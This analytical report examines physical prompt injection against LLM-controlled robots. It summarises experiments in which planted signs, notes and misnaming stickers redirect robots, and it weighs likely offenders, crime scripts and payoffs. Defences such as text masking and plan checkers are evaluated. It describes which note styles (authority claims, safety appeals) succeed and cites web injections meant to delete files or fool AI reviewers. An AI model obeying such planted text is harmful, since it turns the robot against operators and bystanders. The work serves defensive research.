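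They therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound, since errors in reading a real sign would lower them. The bound applies only to this model and these texts, because another text or a more compliant model could produce higher rates. Their success rate is the average share of the attacker's objectives that the robots completed, not the share of trials in which the attack fully succeeded.

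In one task, the attacker wanted the robot to break two objects. A plain instruction placed among the robot's observations achieved 20% of these objectives, while the most effective texts achieved 70%. When the attacker wanted a sequence of four dependent actions, the average for the three texts compared fell from 63% to 15%. Each condition had only five runs, so the differences between individual texts are uncertain, but all three did worse on the longer sequence.

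An attack with a low success rate could still stop the robot from doing its job. With one kind of text, the attacker achieved only 20% of its objectives, but the text prevented the robot from completing its task in all five runs. Without an attack, the robot completed the task in seven runs out of ten. It may be easier to stop a robot than to make it do something specific, and a measure based on the attacker's exact goal can miss this disruption.

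Text could also affect a robot that had not received it. When only the first of two robots had the text in its observations, the second took harmful actions in all five runs, and in three of five when the researchers repeated the test. When only the second robot had the text, the first never took harmful actions. A single call to the model generated both robots' actions in order, so the first robot's observations could influence the second robot's action. In 13 of the 30 runs with several robots and injected text, the team completed both its assigned task and the attacker's objectives, so a supervisor who checked only whether the task was finished would not have noticed the attack.

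In that simulator, the robots carried out almost every harmful action that the model attempted. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* found a much larger gap between plan and execution. Across three simulators, command-like text changed 80.5% of the plans produced by DeepSeek-V4-Pro but led to the attacker's intended result in only 34.6% of cases. Some plans required objects the robot could not reach or actions it could not perform. Breaking an object in a kitchen is a simple goal, which may explain why almost all the attempted actions in the other study succeeded. In this study too, the researchers inserted text into the model's description of its surroundings instead of using a sign.

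In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) used a simulation to test the whole sequence from a visible sticker to a robot's grasp. Their stickers misnamed objects instead of giving orders, so the attack is a borderline case of physical prompt injection. The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%). In some trials, it detected the object with the sticker, explored for several seconds and then came back for that object, because it had stored the false identification in its map.

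Two features of the experiment limit how far this figure applies to household robots. Iranmanesh and Liu started with 1,199 trials and kept only the 59 in which the robot, when not under attack, could find the object and carry it to its destination. In 49 of those, it still failed to put the object down properly. The robot's original software for identifying objects also does not respond to writing, so they added a component that does, to represent other robot designs that use one.

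This component compares part of an image directly with the name of the object the robot is looking for, so a false name can be enough to mislead the robot. The models in the sorting experiment had an explicit destination and never followed an ordinary-looking label. The same ordinary-looking label may therefore mislead one robot and have no effect on another, depending on how each robot's software uses text.

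### Results for newer models

Much of the evidence from robots comes from older models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the models that Ling and colleagues tested are from the same generation or earlier. The high success rates of attacks on these models show that widely used models had the weakness, but they do not measure the rate for a robot installed at the end of 2026.

*Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* tested three more recent models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen-3.6-Plus. Command-like text changed 50.9% of GPT-5.6-luna's plans in one simulator but fewer than 7% in another. Replacing the command with false facts about the surroundings raised the rate in the second simulator to 47.6%. A model that usually ignores unauthorised orders may therefore still act on false information.

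This experiment gives the attacker a large advantage because it supplies the false facts in the form that the robot's perception software would normally produce. With a real sign, the robot would first have to record those facts from the sign. In a physical demonstration, the researchers made a humanoid robot leave its route, but the robot sent no images to the model, so they typed the description of the room themselves.

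The closest evidence on printed text and recent models comes from smart glasses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took more than 200 photographs of indoor scenes with Meta's glasses for *Devil in the Lens* and tested 12 models on them. In a navigation task, the printed text led Qwen3-VL-235B to give the wrong direction in every trial, while GPT-4o and two Claude models never did. The measure was stricter than Ling and colleagues' because it excluded wrong directions that the model openly attributed to the text.

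Gemini 3 Flash, one of the newest models in the test, failed 53.8% of the time on navigation, compared with 23.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a task about whether the way ahead was safe, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 88.4% of trials and Gemini 3 Flash in none. So a new version can be more resistant in one task and less resistant in another. The largest Qwen model was also the most vulnerable overall, so its greater capability did not protect it.

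Research on software agents, which work with web pages, files and code rather than physical surroundings, supports this. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in more than 41,000 attack runs and found that greater capability alone did not make a model robust. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models, and a model's family and training mattered more than its capability.

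These rates are far below those in the robot studies, but the competition's test was harder for attackers because the agent had to carry out a harmful action and also meet conditions about hiding it. Participants did have an advantage over someone who puts up a sign in a corridor, since they could see the full conversation. The low rates suggest that some developers have made progress against injected instructions, but the rates can't be applied to robots.

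Robot models are changing quickly. *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey from November 2026, cites Google's announcements of Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen for robotics. None of the robot attack studies tested either model or showed a printed sign to a robot running any model released in 2026. The success rate of a planted sign on the newest robots is therefore unknown, and could be much lower or higher than the published figures.

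### What an attacker would need

The experiments allow a rough ranking of attacks by the preparation they require. An untrained person could carry out the attacks in the first two rows below.

| Attack | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking label on a sorting task | Paper and access to the place | No successes for Samarakoon and colleagues |
| Note that claims authority | The same, and a correct guess about the robot's task | 6–80%, depending on model and command |
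| Sticker that misnames an object | Brief access and knowledge of the robot's targets and likely route | 67.8% for Iranmanesh and Liu, on a modified robot |
| Sign developed on other models | Programming skill and images of similar places | 80–98% on a real vehicle for Ling and colleagues, by a generous measure |
| Sign developed on the target's own model | Programming skill, the system prompt, repeated queries and images of the scene | 42–92.5% on a small real vehicle for Burbano and colleagues |

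Someone with no technical training could write a note like those in the sorting experiment, which were short, in ordinary language, and not tuned by computer. But Samarakoon and colleagues knew which baskets were available and what the robot was supposed to do, and they could try 20 notes. A stranger would probably have one or two attempts and no way of knowing in advance which note would work on the model. Success on the first attempt would depend largely on luck, especially if the attacker wanted one particular result.

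Preparing a sign reduces the role of luck, but how much it helps varies by task. When Burbano and colleagues left out one stage of their tuning, the success rate fell from 72.8% to 25.5% on the landing task with GPT-4o, but only from 92.0% to 86.5% on the tracking task. A partly prepared sign can therefore work almost as well as a fully prepared one, or much worse, and an attacker would have to test it to find out which.

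Knowing exactly what the robot's camera sees also helps an attacker. Signs that the same team made for individual landing images succeeded in 84.4% of trials on those images but only 48.4% on new ones. An employee who can watch the camera feed would have a considerable advantage over a passer-by. Published research code can reduce the programming work, but it does not include the system prompt or a view of the site.

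Some objectives would remain difficult even for a prepared attacker. The poor results for four-step sequences suggest that making a robot open a door, fetch a parcel and deliver it somewhere else is much harder than making it stop or choose the wrong container. This inference rests on tests of an older, inexpensive model in a simulated kitchen, and more capable planners may handle long sequences better, including those an attacker wants carried out.

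### From the laboratory to the street

For a planted sign to change what a robot does, three things have to happen. The robot must capture the sign legibly, its model must change the plan, and the robot must be able to carry out the new plan. The probability of success on one encounter is

P = r × c × e

where r is the probability that the camera captures readable text, c is the probability that the plan changes once the model has the text, and e is the probability that the robot completes the changed plan. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro give c as about 0.80 and e as about 0.43, which produces the 34.6% success rate when the text arrives perfectly. If a camera captured a legible sign on half of its passes, the rate would fall to about 17%. The figure of one half is only an illustration, since nobody has published a value of r for robots in ordinary use.

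Laboratory conditions usually keep r high. In the sorting experiment, an overhead camera had a clear view of the note in every photograph. When Li and colleagues increased the distance from one metre to two and a half, their success rate fell from 66.7% to 28.6% on Qwen3-VL-235B and from 26.2% to zero on GPT-4o. In a city simulation, Ling and colleagues' success rate on GPT-4o dropped from 92% to 8% when the sign took up only a small part of the image. A robot that passes quickly, at an angle or behind other people may never get a usable image.

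The published rates also exclude robots on which the attack could not begin. Many robots in use do not take open-ended instructions from their surroundings, and for them c may be close to zero.

There is one respect in which the street could favour the attacker. A laboratory trial is a single encounter, whereas a sign may stay up for hours and meet many robots, much as one sticker on a ticket machine can catch several drivers. If each encounter had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 encounters would be

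1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 ≈ 64%

Encounters with the same sign would probably not be independent. In the sorting experiment, the outcome depended strongly on the combination of note, command and model, so a fleet of identical robots on the same errand might all ignore a sign or all follow it. A sign that worked could then affect every one of them that passed until somebody took it down.

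## Who would plant a sign for a robot, and what they would gain

There appears to be no public record of anyone outside research planting text to redirect a robot. People have trapped robotaxis with traffic cones, kicked over delivery robots and put instructions for AI systems in web pages. These acts share some features with physical prompt injection, but none involves a planted sign. Any account of who would plant one, and why, must therefore be inferred from similar offences and laboratory results.

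The lack of records is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A robot that stops in front of a sign looks much like one that has broken down. The operator has camera images that could show which happened, but may see no reason to publish them. Police forces that struggle to find QR fraud in their own databases are unlikely to have a category for signs planted to mislead robots.

### Two crime scripts

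The table compares a script for QR fraud, based on the British and American cases, with a hypothetical script for a planted sign.

| Stage | QR fraud in a car park | Planted sign for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Set up a website and a payment account, and print stickers | Find out which robots pass and what they do, and make a sign |
| Place | Attach the sticker to a machine that drivers trust | Put the text where a robot's camera will see it |
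| Wait | Drivers enter their card details, and the website records them | Robots pass, usually with no report of what they did |
| Collect | Money arrives in an account, wherever the offender is | Usually nothing, unless someone is there to take goods |
| Leave | The offender has already gone, but the website and account leave a trail | The offender may also have gone, and only the sign remains |

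The scripts differ at the collection stage. A driver who scans a fake code can pay by bank card on the offender's payment page, so the offender collects money without being there. A delivery robot normally has no card. If a sign sends it the wrong way, the operator loses time and perhaps a customer, but the person who put up the sign receives none of what the operator loses.

An offender who wants to profit has to add a step, such as meeting the robot to take its cargo or demanding money from the operator in exchange for stopping. These steps carry risks that the QR fraudster avoids, because a thief has to stand in front of the robot's cameras and an extortionist has to contact the victim and receive a payment.

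The waiting stage is also less useful to someone who plants a sign. A QR code fraudster can tell from their website which car parks are worth another visit, but someone who plants a sign for a robot must stay and watch, or come back later, to learn whether it worked. They also have more need to find out, because a sign that works on one model may never work on another, whereas a QR code opens the same page on every phone.

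A planted sign, at least a crude one, is easier to prepare because it needs no website or payment account. Without a payment trail, the offender would also be harder to trace.

The comparison would change if robots could spend money. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists unauthorised transactions among the purposes of text it found planted on malicious websites. Some software agents can make purchases, so the missing stage already exists for them. A robot that paid for its own charging or bought supplies would be exposed in the same way if text in its surroundings could influence the payment.

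### Six kinds of offender

Oruma et al. (2022) reviewed research on threats to social robots (robots built to interact with people) in public spaces, and set out to identify the likely attackers and their motives. The table below lists who might plant a sign to mislead a robot and what they would gain. Its entries are judgements based on the records and experiments, not measurements.

| Offender | Motive | Likely skill | Likely access | Likely persistence |
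|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | Money | Moderate, with help from an organised group | Public places | High while it pays |
| Thief | The robot's cargo or parts | Low | Public places, but must be present to collect | Moderate, with a switch to easier targets |
| Prankster | Amusement or an audience | Low | Public places | Low, though others may copy the prank |
| Protester | Attention, or fewer robots | Low to moderate | Public places | High |
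| Business rival | The operator's customers | Can pay for it | Public places, or as a customer | High but cautious |
| Insider or site owner | To hide a theft, influence an inspection or keep robots away | Varies widely | Knows the robot's task and can put up signs without attracting notice | High |

An organised fraudster has little reason to switch from targeting drivers to targeting robots. The British car park data imply an average reported loss of about £220, and the robots now in service offer nothing comparable. In a robot delivery, the only person with a payment card may be the customer, whom a fraudster can reach more directly with a sticker, an email or a letter.

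A thief has more to gain but may not need a sign, because anyone who can get close enough to kick a robot over can also try its lid. *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026) is a *New York Times* report on American delivery robots that *The Business Times* carried in October. The incidents it lists from the past year were attempts to damage robots rather than to steal from them. A sign would help a thief mainly if it brought the robot to a quieter place, and the simulated kitchen experiment suggests that such multi-step outcomes are hard to produce. In a warehouse, getting a single item put in the wrong container might be enough, but few strangers can walk into one.

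### Cones, eggs and kicks

Traffic cones are the nearest thing on record to planted signs for robots. A cone has no words on it, but a driverless car acts on its meaning and cannot detect who put it there. In July 2023 the activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a video showing how to disable robotaxis in San Francisco by placing a cone on the bonnet. The group was campaigning against the expansion of the Waymo and Cruise services, according to *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023).

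An organiser told NPR that the group had thought a cone on a driverless car was "a funny image that could captivate people". The act was therefore both a prank and a protest, so one person can fit more than one of the types in the table. Members of the group spoke to NPR only on condition of anonymity because it was unclear whether their actions were legal.

The law was still unclear in Denver three years later. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) describes a police report on a man who blocks the cars with his own Toyota and with cones, then throws eggs at them. Officers believe he is behind about 30 attacks since Waymo opened its service there in September 2026. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) explains that the cones work because the cars treat them as marking places they must not enter.

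Police have photographs and video of the man, and they traced his car to a company that leases vehicles to ride-hailing drivers. But a spokesman for the district attorney said that without damage, his office did not believe anyone had committed a crime. Officials were still collecting evidence and looking for a legal way to stop him.

Waymo says it suffered a loss because it had to take cars out of service and clean them. Stumpf puts the cleaning cost at up to $2,000, while Tangermann gives roughly $2,000 as the total for all the incidents. If Tangermann is right, each attack cost the company about $67.

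If prosecutors took the same view of planted signs, a sign that only delayed a robot would carry little legal risk in Denver. Other places may be stricter. In Philadelphia, police arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications, on 14 October 2026 for standing in front of a delivery robot. She had done this regularly and usually delayed a robot for a few minutes, according to *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026).

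Open violence is more likely to lead to an arrest than planting a sign. One Saturday afternoon in July 2026, a bystander filmed a man attacking a Waymo car, which was fitted with cameras, on a busy street in East Hollywood. *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) reported his arrest on the Monday.

Marvin, the man in Denver and the man in East Hollywood all had to be at the scene when the robot was. Someone who plants a sign can put it up when no robot is near, because it can take effect after they leave. The robot's camera will record the sign later but may never record the person who put it up. Apparently nobody saw anyone put up the 64 stickers in Manhattan, which suggests that the chance of being caught in the act may be small.

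However, a sign is an unreliable way to stop a robot. Even notes that claimed authority, the most successful kind in the sorting experiment, failed in at least a fifth of trials on every model. Protesters who do not mind being seen have a better method, because a person standing on the pavement can block a delivery robot without knowing anything about its model. A sign would suit people who want to disrupt robots repeatedly and stay anonymous, or who want a robot to do something odd rather than just stop.

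The Denver case is also the closest on record to an attack by a business rival. The company that owns the man's car supplies cars to Lyft drivers, Lyft competes with Waymo, and Tangermann suggests that the man may resent driverless taxis. This is a guess about his motive, and no published account connects Lyft or the leasing company to what he did.

A driver who is losing fares might gain a few passengers if a robotaxi is out of service for an afternoon. A rival company could gain far more, but if it were caught it would face lawsuits and might lose its operating licence, so it would need a method that it could deny having used.

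### Text planted for AI systems online

People plant text for AI systems on web pages, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how common this is, how people do it and what they want to achieve. The motives are the most useful part for understanding planted signs, because the web is the one place where many people have already had the chance to instruct somebody else's AI.

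Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. Its researchers first looked for phrases common in such attacks, then used a Gemini model to assess the intent of the suspicious text and whether it was out of place in the document, and finally checked the results by hand. Google acknowledges that the method can miss unusual wording, so it is most likely to have overlooked the more skilful attempts.

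According to the extract in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google's researchers mostly found individual website authors who seemed to be running experiments or pranks. Some pages included instructions to delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google thought these were unlikely to succeed. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though that could reflect a modest number of extra pages.

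Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* brings together findings from Google and the security company Forcepoint. The harmless cases include attempts to change an AI's tone or to have an AI summary pass advice on to readers. Other cases include attempts to manipulate search results, steal data, destroy files and keep AI agents away from a site's content. Unit 42 reports what it calls its first observed case of text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. It also found an attempt to promote a phishing site that impersonated a well-known betting platform.

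If planted signs followed the same pattern, the first people to try them would mostly be curious or joking, and commercial attempts would be fewer and come later. They may not follow it, because text on a web page costs almost nothing, can reach AI systems anywhere and exposes its author to little risk. A physical sign reaches only the robots that pass it, and someone has to go out and put it up.

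Many of the people who plant this text on the web own the page it is on, and this finding does carry over well to physical signs. The physical equivalent is a place manager, such as a shopkeeper or landlord, who puts up a sign on their own property. They have every opportunity to put up text and attract no suspicion by doing so, although security researchers tend to imagine a stranger with a piece of paper.

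A café owner who is tired of delivery robots blocking the door might put up a notice telling them to go another way. The notice resembles a "No Parking" sign, except that it is addressed to somebody else's machine. Whether this is an offence, a nuisance or a reasonable use of private property probably depends on local law and on what the robot does next. Website authors who try to keep AI agents away from their content are doing much the same thing.

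An owner who wants to influence an inspection has a worse motive. The advertisement in Unit 42's case was meant to pass an AI reviewer's check, and a factory that failed its safety inspections might be tempted to deceive an inspection robot in the same way. With a robot like Spot, the realistic danger is a false reading, which would be ordinary inspection fraud.

Employees may know the robot's instructions and route. They might also be able to try several signs and watch the results, which a stranger could not do without attracting attention. A warehouse worker who wanted to hide a theft could gain from one misplaced item, so the sign would not need to work reliably on many robots. None of the incidents above involves an employee, so this type is based entirely on inference.

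### Forecasts from University College London

Researchers at University College London have tried to anticipate crimes involving robots before there are enough cases to count. Their review, *Social Robots and Future Crime*, covers 388 academic and non-academic articles and identifies 18 crime threats and 17 possible countermeasures. The threats include fraud, trespassing, espionage and abuse of the robots themselves. The countermeasures include many technical changes, as well as rights for social robots.

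The second stage, reported in *Anticipating Crime and Security Risks Enabled by Social Robots*, drew on experts instead of documents. Over two days, 21 experts identified and ranked threats, listing 21 of them, again with 17 countermeasures. The meeting appears to be the one that techUK, a trade association for technology companies, advertised for 2 and 3 December 2024 at a conference centre in Buckinghamshire. The organisers wanted participants from universities, government, industry, law enforcement and civil society.

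The experts gave the highest risk ratings to three groups of threats: using a robot's social features for fraud and manipulation; using robots to spread hate, extremism or disinformation; and using them for harassment, stalking or coercive control. In all three, the offender uses the robot to harm people, whereas a planted sign targets the robot itself, at least at first. A sign could also harm a person if it caused a robot to pass false information to someone who trusted it. The offender could then gain money by defrauding that person.

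The experts considered registration or identity markers for robots, advance risk assessments, and cybersecurity measures among the most promising countermeasures. Registration would help a pedestrian find out who owns a robot, but it would do little against a planted sign, because the robot still could not identify who wrote the text.

Brown, Johnson and Tuptuk (2025), in *A scoping study*, collected 70 news articles about crimes involving connected and autonomous vehicles, along with academic papers on crime and security. They identified 22 threats, and experts at a two-day workshop added six more. The experts then rated all 28 for harm, achievability, frequency and how hard they would be to defeat. Illegal transportation, vehicle theft, parts theft, ransom and vandalism were among the highest rated.

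Vandalism was a safe prediction, since people had been attacking driverless cars for years. Ransom is more interesting because it gives the person planting the signs a way to collect money. An extortionist would only need to convince the operator that the disruption would continue until the operator paid, without having to profit from each misled robot. But a threat based on paper signs would be weak if the operator could take the signs down or change the software.

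Other forecasts deal mostly with different problems. *Risk analysis for forecasting cyberattacks against connected and autonomous vehicles* (2021) developed six scenarios, including joyriding, kidnapping and domestic abuse, and emphasized attackers who break into vehicles remotely. Europol, the European Union's police agency, has concentrated on criminals' use of robots and drones, for example to carry illegal goods or watch a building, according to Rocking Robots.

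The Police Foundation's *AI enabled future crime* describes an earlier UCL exercise as "necessarily speculative", and the same applies to other results of this kind. They are evidence of what informed people worry about, but they can't be used to predict how often anyone will plant a sign. A crime can also rank low for severity and still be common, as the kicking of delivery robots suggests.

### The payoff from one sign

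In rational choice terms, the expected payoff from one sign, for someone who plants signs to make money, is

V = N·p·G − C − q·L

where N is the number of robots exposed to the sign, p is the success rate per robot, G is the offender's gain from each success, C is the cost of making and placing the sign, q is the chance of being caught, and L is the offender's loss if caught. The first term is the expected income, and the other two are the costs.

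No study has measured most of these quantities for planted signs, so the values below are assumptions. Suppose 40 robots pass the sign, making and placing it costs £5, and q·L is £10, as it would be for a 1% chance of losing £1,000. The success rate of 0.27 is the average for GPT-4o in the sorting experiment, and 0.04 represents a more resistant robot.

| Robots exposed (N) | Success rate (p) | Gain per success (G) | Expected income | Payoff after £15 in costs |
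|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.27 | £2 | £21.60 | £6.60 |
| 40 | 0.04 | £2 | £3.20 | −£11.80 |
| 40 | 0.04 | £50 | £80.00 | £65.00 |

If each misled robot brings in £2, the sign breaks even at a success rate of about 19%, so it makes a small profit against the less resistant robot and a loss against the more resistant one. If each brings in £50, the break-even rate is only 0.75%. A success rate of 4% would therefore put off someone who makes £2 per robot but would still offer an attractive return to someone who could make £50. What the robot carries or controls may therefore matter as much as how easily a sign can mislead it.

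The value of 0.27 favours the offender because it assumes that the camera always captures the sign and the robot always carries out the changed plan. If the camera captured the sign half the time and the robot completed 43% of changed plans, p would fall to about 0.06. At £2 per success, the offender would then lose about £10.

By the same arithmetic, an ordinary QR sticker looks far more profitable. At an average loss of £220 per victim, one driver would cover the cost of 14 stickers at £15 each. This ignores the cost of the website and the organisers' share of the money, and the average includes only people who reported a loss. Even so, the gap is wide enough to explain why a fraudster would keep targeting drivers.

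A positive average payoff can also come with a high chance of loss. If every robot responded the same way, the first row of the table would become a 27% chance of gaining £65 and a 73% chance of losing £15. The average gain would still be £6.60, but most people who tried it once would lose money and might not try again.

An offender who could see the result might do better by repeating whatever worked. Suppose that a sign has only a 4% chance of working, but that a sign that works does so on every robot of the same type. At £2 per success, the first sign loses £11.80 on average. Each further site where the offender could reuse a successful sign adds £2.60 to the expected value of the first attempt, so five further sites would be enough to make the plan profitable. This assumes that the offender can tell success from failure and that the operator doesn't react in the meantime.

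The third row is too optimistic for a thief. The formula counts the risk of being caught only once per sign, but a thief takes a new risk each time they meet a robot and remove its contents. The expected number of successes in that row is 1.6, so the £65 profit would disappear if each collection added about £41 in expected losses from being caught.

Offenders act on the values they believe. Someone who had read only the highest published rate for CHAI, 95.5%, and applied it to the first row would expect to make £61.40. If the true rate were 4%, they would lose £11.80, and without any report from the robots they might not discover the mistake for some time. Such a false belief could lead people to plant signs that never work.

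If a site owner puts up a lawful notice, q·L is close to zero. The owner is also the person who would normally remove a suspicious sign, so over a year 1,000 robots might encounter the notice instead of 40. At a success rate of 4% and a benefit of £2 for each robot that goes elsewhere, the owner would be £75 better off. The café owner would probably not think of it in these terms, but the calculation explains why such a notice could stay up even if it rarely worked.

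### Thrill and protest

The formula works less well for people who do not want money. Assigning a value in pounds to a laugh or a political statement would only restate what the person had already decided to do. The more serious problem is that the terms no longer combine in the same way.

Three men in Sacramento filmed themselves toppling a delivery robot and slamming it on the pavement, and captioned the video with a line about protecting the world from AI. The Business Times reports that it received nearly 2.5 million views. Their reward came from the audience, and toppling 40 robots would not have made it 40 times as large, so a prankster with a camera may need only one success.

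The relevant quantity is then the chance of at least one success. Over 40 independent encounters, this is almost 100% at a success rate of 0.27 and still about 80% at a rate of 0.04. The more resistant robot reduces the expected number of successes from 10.8 to 1.6. Someone who earned £2 each time would make £3.20 instead of £21.60, but a prankster who was willing to wait would hardly be affected. If the robots were identical and all reacted in the same way, the chance at the lower rate would fall from 80% to 4%, so a prankster's prospects depend heavily on how varied the robots are.

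A protester may also benefit from being caught. The formula counts arrest as a loss, which it presumably was for the members of Safe Street Rebel who wanted to stay anonymous. But Sottile reports that Marvin said after her arrest in Philadelphia that she would block robots again. She argues that her case raises questions about public space and the legal protection of robots, and the arrest brought those questions to a national audience. For a protester in her position, L could be negative, and a higher chance of being caught would then make the protest more attractive.

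Marvin's protest depended on people seeing a person in the robot's way. A planted sign would suit such a protester badly, because it works best when nobody knows who put it there. It would be more useful to someone who wanted robots off the pavement but did not want to appear in court. That person might keep replacing the sign for months despite making no money from it.

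## Making robots harder to instruct through signs

Several research groups have tested technical defences against injected instructions, which criminologists would call target hardening. A defence can change the image before the model receives it, change the model's instructions, check the plan the model produces, or check each action before the motors carry it out. It can make an attack harder by requiring more skill to write or tune a sign, more knowledge of the robot and its task, more opportunity to rehearse, or access to a place or a secret key. Defences usually also make the robot less able to use genuine writing.

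Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences on their sorting task, running each against all 20 attack notes in 1,800 trials per model. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Separate second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
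| Masking all text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers used the same 20 notes with and without the defences and left optimised attacks to future work. The figures therefore measure how well each defence stops those notes, not what an attacker could achieve by learning about the defence and rewriting the note.

### Telling the model to ignore text

The simplest defence is to add a few sentences to the model's standing instructions, stating that the workspace may contain printed text and that the model should follow only the operator's task. The photograph and the command stay the same, and no other software checks the plan.

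On GPT-4o, the remaining 6.7% amounts to about 120 successful trials. About half of these came from two notes that still worked every time when the operator's command stated a sorting rule, with 30 trials each. Someone who happened to use one of these notes on a robot given that command would not notice the defence. The instruction mainly makes attacks harder by forcing an attacker to find out which notes still work, since writing a note takes no more skill than before.

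Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that the instruction helped Gemini more because Gemini more often mentions a note and explicitly rejects it. GPT-4o more often ignores a note without mentioning it, so a rule about notes may add little to what it already does. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it.

Telling a robot to distrust a source of information can also make it miss real dangers. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, studied false spoken warnings rather than signs. They gave four models simulated household tasks and compared a baseline prompt, which treated audio as trustworthy, with six defensive prompts. The five most effective warnings stopped the robot in an average of 67.6% of trials under the baseline prompt. This fell to 11.7% when the prompt told the model to treat all audio as unreliable, but every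 model then responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards.

Robots that stopped less often did not always get more work done. With the distrustful prompt, Qwen3-VL stopped in only 10% of attack trials but was disrupted in 98%, mostly because it kept acknowledging the warning instead of continuing its task. Steinberg and Gal attribute 31.5 percentage points of this disruption to the attack. The rest also occurred without a false warning, so the distrustful prompt itself may have slowed the robot.

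Models are less inclined to obey words in an image than typed words. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes a defence based on this for software that handles documents and emails, which converts untrusted text into a picture before the model receives it. A robot with a camera already has this advantage because it receives signs as images, but the undefended results on the sorting task show that this is not enough. The robot loses the advantage if its software transcribes the sign and passes the words to the model as typed text. Developers can avoid this transcription step without taking any information away from the robot.

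### Asking a second time

In the second defence, the model produces a plan in the usual way. A new call to the same model, with no memory of the first call, then receives the photograph, the operator's command and the proposed plan. It judges whether the plan follows the command and returns a corrected version, which the robot would carry out.

The second call receives the same photograph, including the note, so one piece of text can mislead both calls. On Gemini, most of the attacks that still succeeded used notes that appealed to safety. On GPT-4o, they mainly combined notes that claimed authority with the command that stated a sorting rule. The extra call was not always better than the simple instruction. On Gemini, it let through about 52 of 1,800 attacks, compared with about five for the instruction.

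The note could not mislead a checker that received only the command and the plan, not the photograph. The checker could still detect that the command specified the blue basket and the plan specified the red one. However, it could not determine whether the robot had a good reason to change the plan, such as a full basket. Samarakoon and colleagues did not test this version.

Even with the photograph, this defence makes justified changes harder. If a delivery robot avoids a corridor because of a genuine warning about a wet floor, it has departed from its original instructions, and a strict checker would send it back through the corridor. A checker that allowed departures for safety could also let through notes that make false claims about safety. The second call also takes time, which matters more for a moving vehicle than for a robot arm at a table.

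The main extra effort for an attacker is testing the sign beforehand. Its text has to change the robot's plan and then pass a separate check, so a stranger with a single attempt is less likely to succeed than someone who has tested the sign on the same planning and checking calls.

### Masking all the text

Text masking covers any writing in the image with a plain colour before the model receives it. Optical character recognition (OCR), software that finds and reads writing, locates the areas to cover. The model still receives the operator's command, but it cannot follow a planted sign, however persuasive the wording, because the photograph contains no legible writing.

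None of the 5,400 attack trials across the three models succeeded. But the masking happens before the model is involved, so the trials tested it on only 60 different photographs, showing 20 notes in three table arrangements. Even if those 60 were a random sample of signs, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%, at 95% confidence. The sample was not random, because every note was printed on paper and lay in the same position under an overhead camera. The result shows that removing the text stops the attack, but it is much weaker evidence of how reliably OCR would find text from a moving robot.

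All three defences did not affect performance on the sorting task when the note was harmless. The task is a weak test of whether masking impairs a robot, because the robot could recognise the fruit by its shape and the baskets by their colour. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that the defences may impair robots that must read warehouse shelves, food packaging or medicine labels. If two medicine bottles differ only in their labels, a robot that receives masked images cannot tell them apart.

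A warehouse could recover some of this ability with barcodes. A separate scanner would read the code and look it up in the stock database, and the model would receive only the item's identity. This would work for goods the operator has registered, but not for a handwritten note about a damaged shelf.

Another compromise would be to mask everything except the labels that the robot needs for its task. This would not protect against a false label on the object itself, like the stickers in Iranmanesh and Liu's simulation, because the robot has to read the text there. Samarakoon and colleagues did not study this attack in detail.

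Full masking mainly increases the skill an attacker needs. The attacker has to produce text that the OCR software misses but the model can still read, and would normally need to test it on similar software first. Someone with only a pen and paper would have little chance if the OCR software worked well.

### Removing only suspicious text

Selective filters are meant to leave useful writing readable. Li and colleagues built one for smart glasses. OCR finds each piece of text, and a language model scores it from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction. The filter blurs anything that scores above 0.7 and leaves the rest for the main model to read.

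The filter sharply reduced most of the high attack success rates, but rarely to zero. In the navigation task, the rate on Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 100% to 11.5%. In the task about whether the way ahead was safe, it fell from 88.4% to 7.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 61.5% to 23.0% on Claude Sonnet 4. The percentages imply about 26 trials per task for each model, so 23.0% is probably six trials.

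The researchers also tried a method that works inside the model. It compares the numerical representations of the original and filtered images and suppresses the parts that differ unusually strongly. In tests on two models, success rates in the navigation task fell to exactly the same values as with the filter alone, so the results give no evidence that the extra step helps. The method also requires access to the model's internal calculations, which customers of a commercial model usually do not have.

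*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) replaces text in the image instead of covering it. The target model first identifies writing that might affect its answer. The defence then makes two copies of the image, replacing that writing with different irrelevant words in each, and asks the model the same question about both. If the two answers match, the defence uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the model's answer to the original image.

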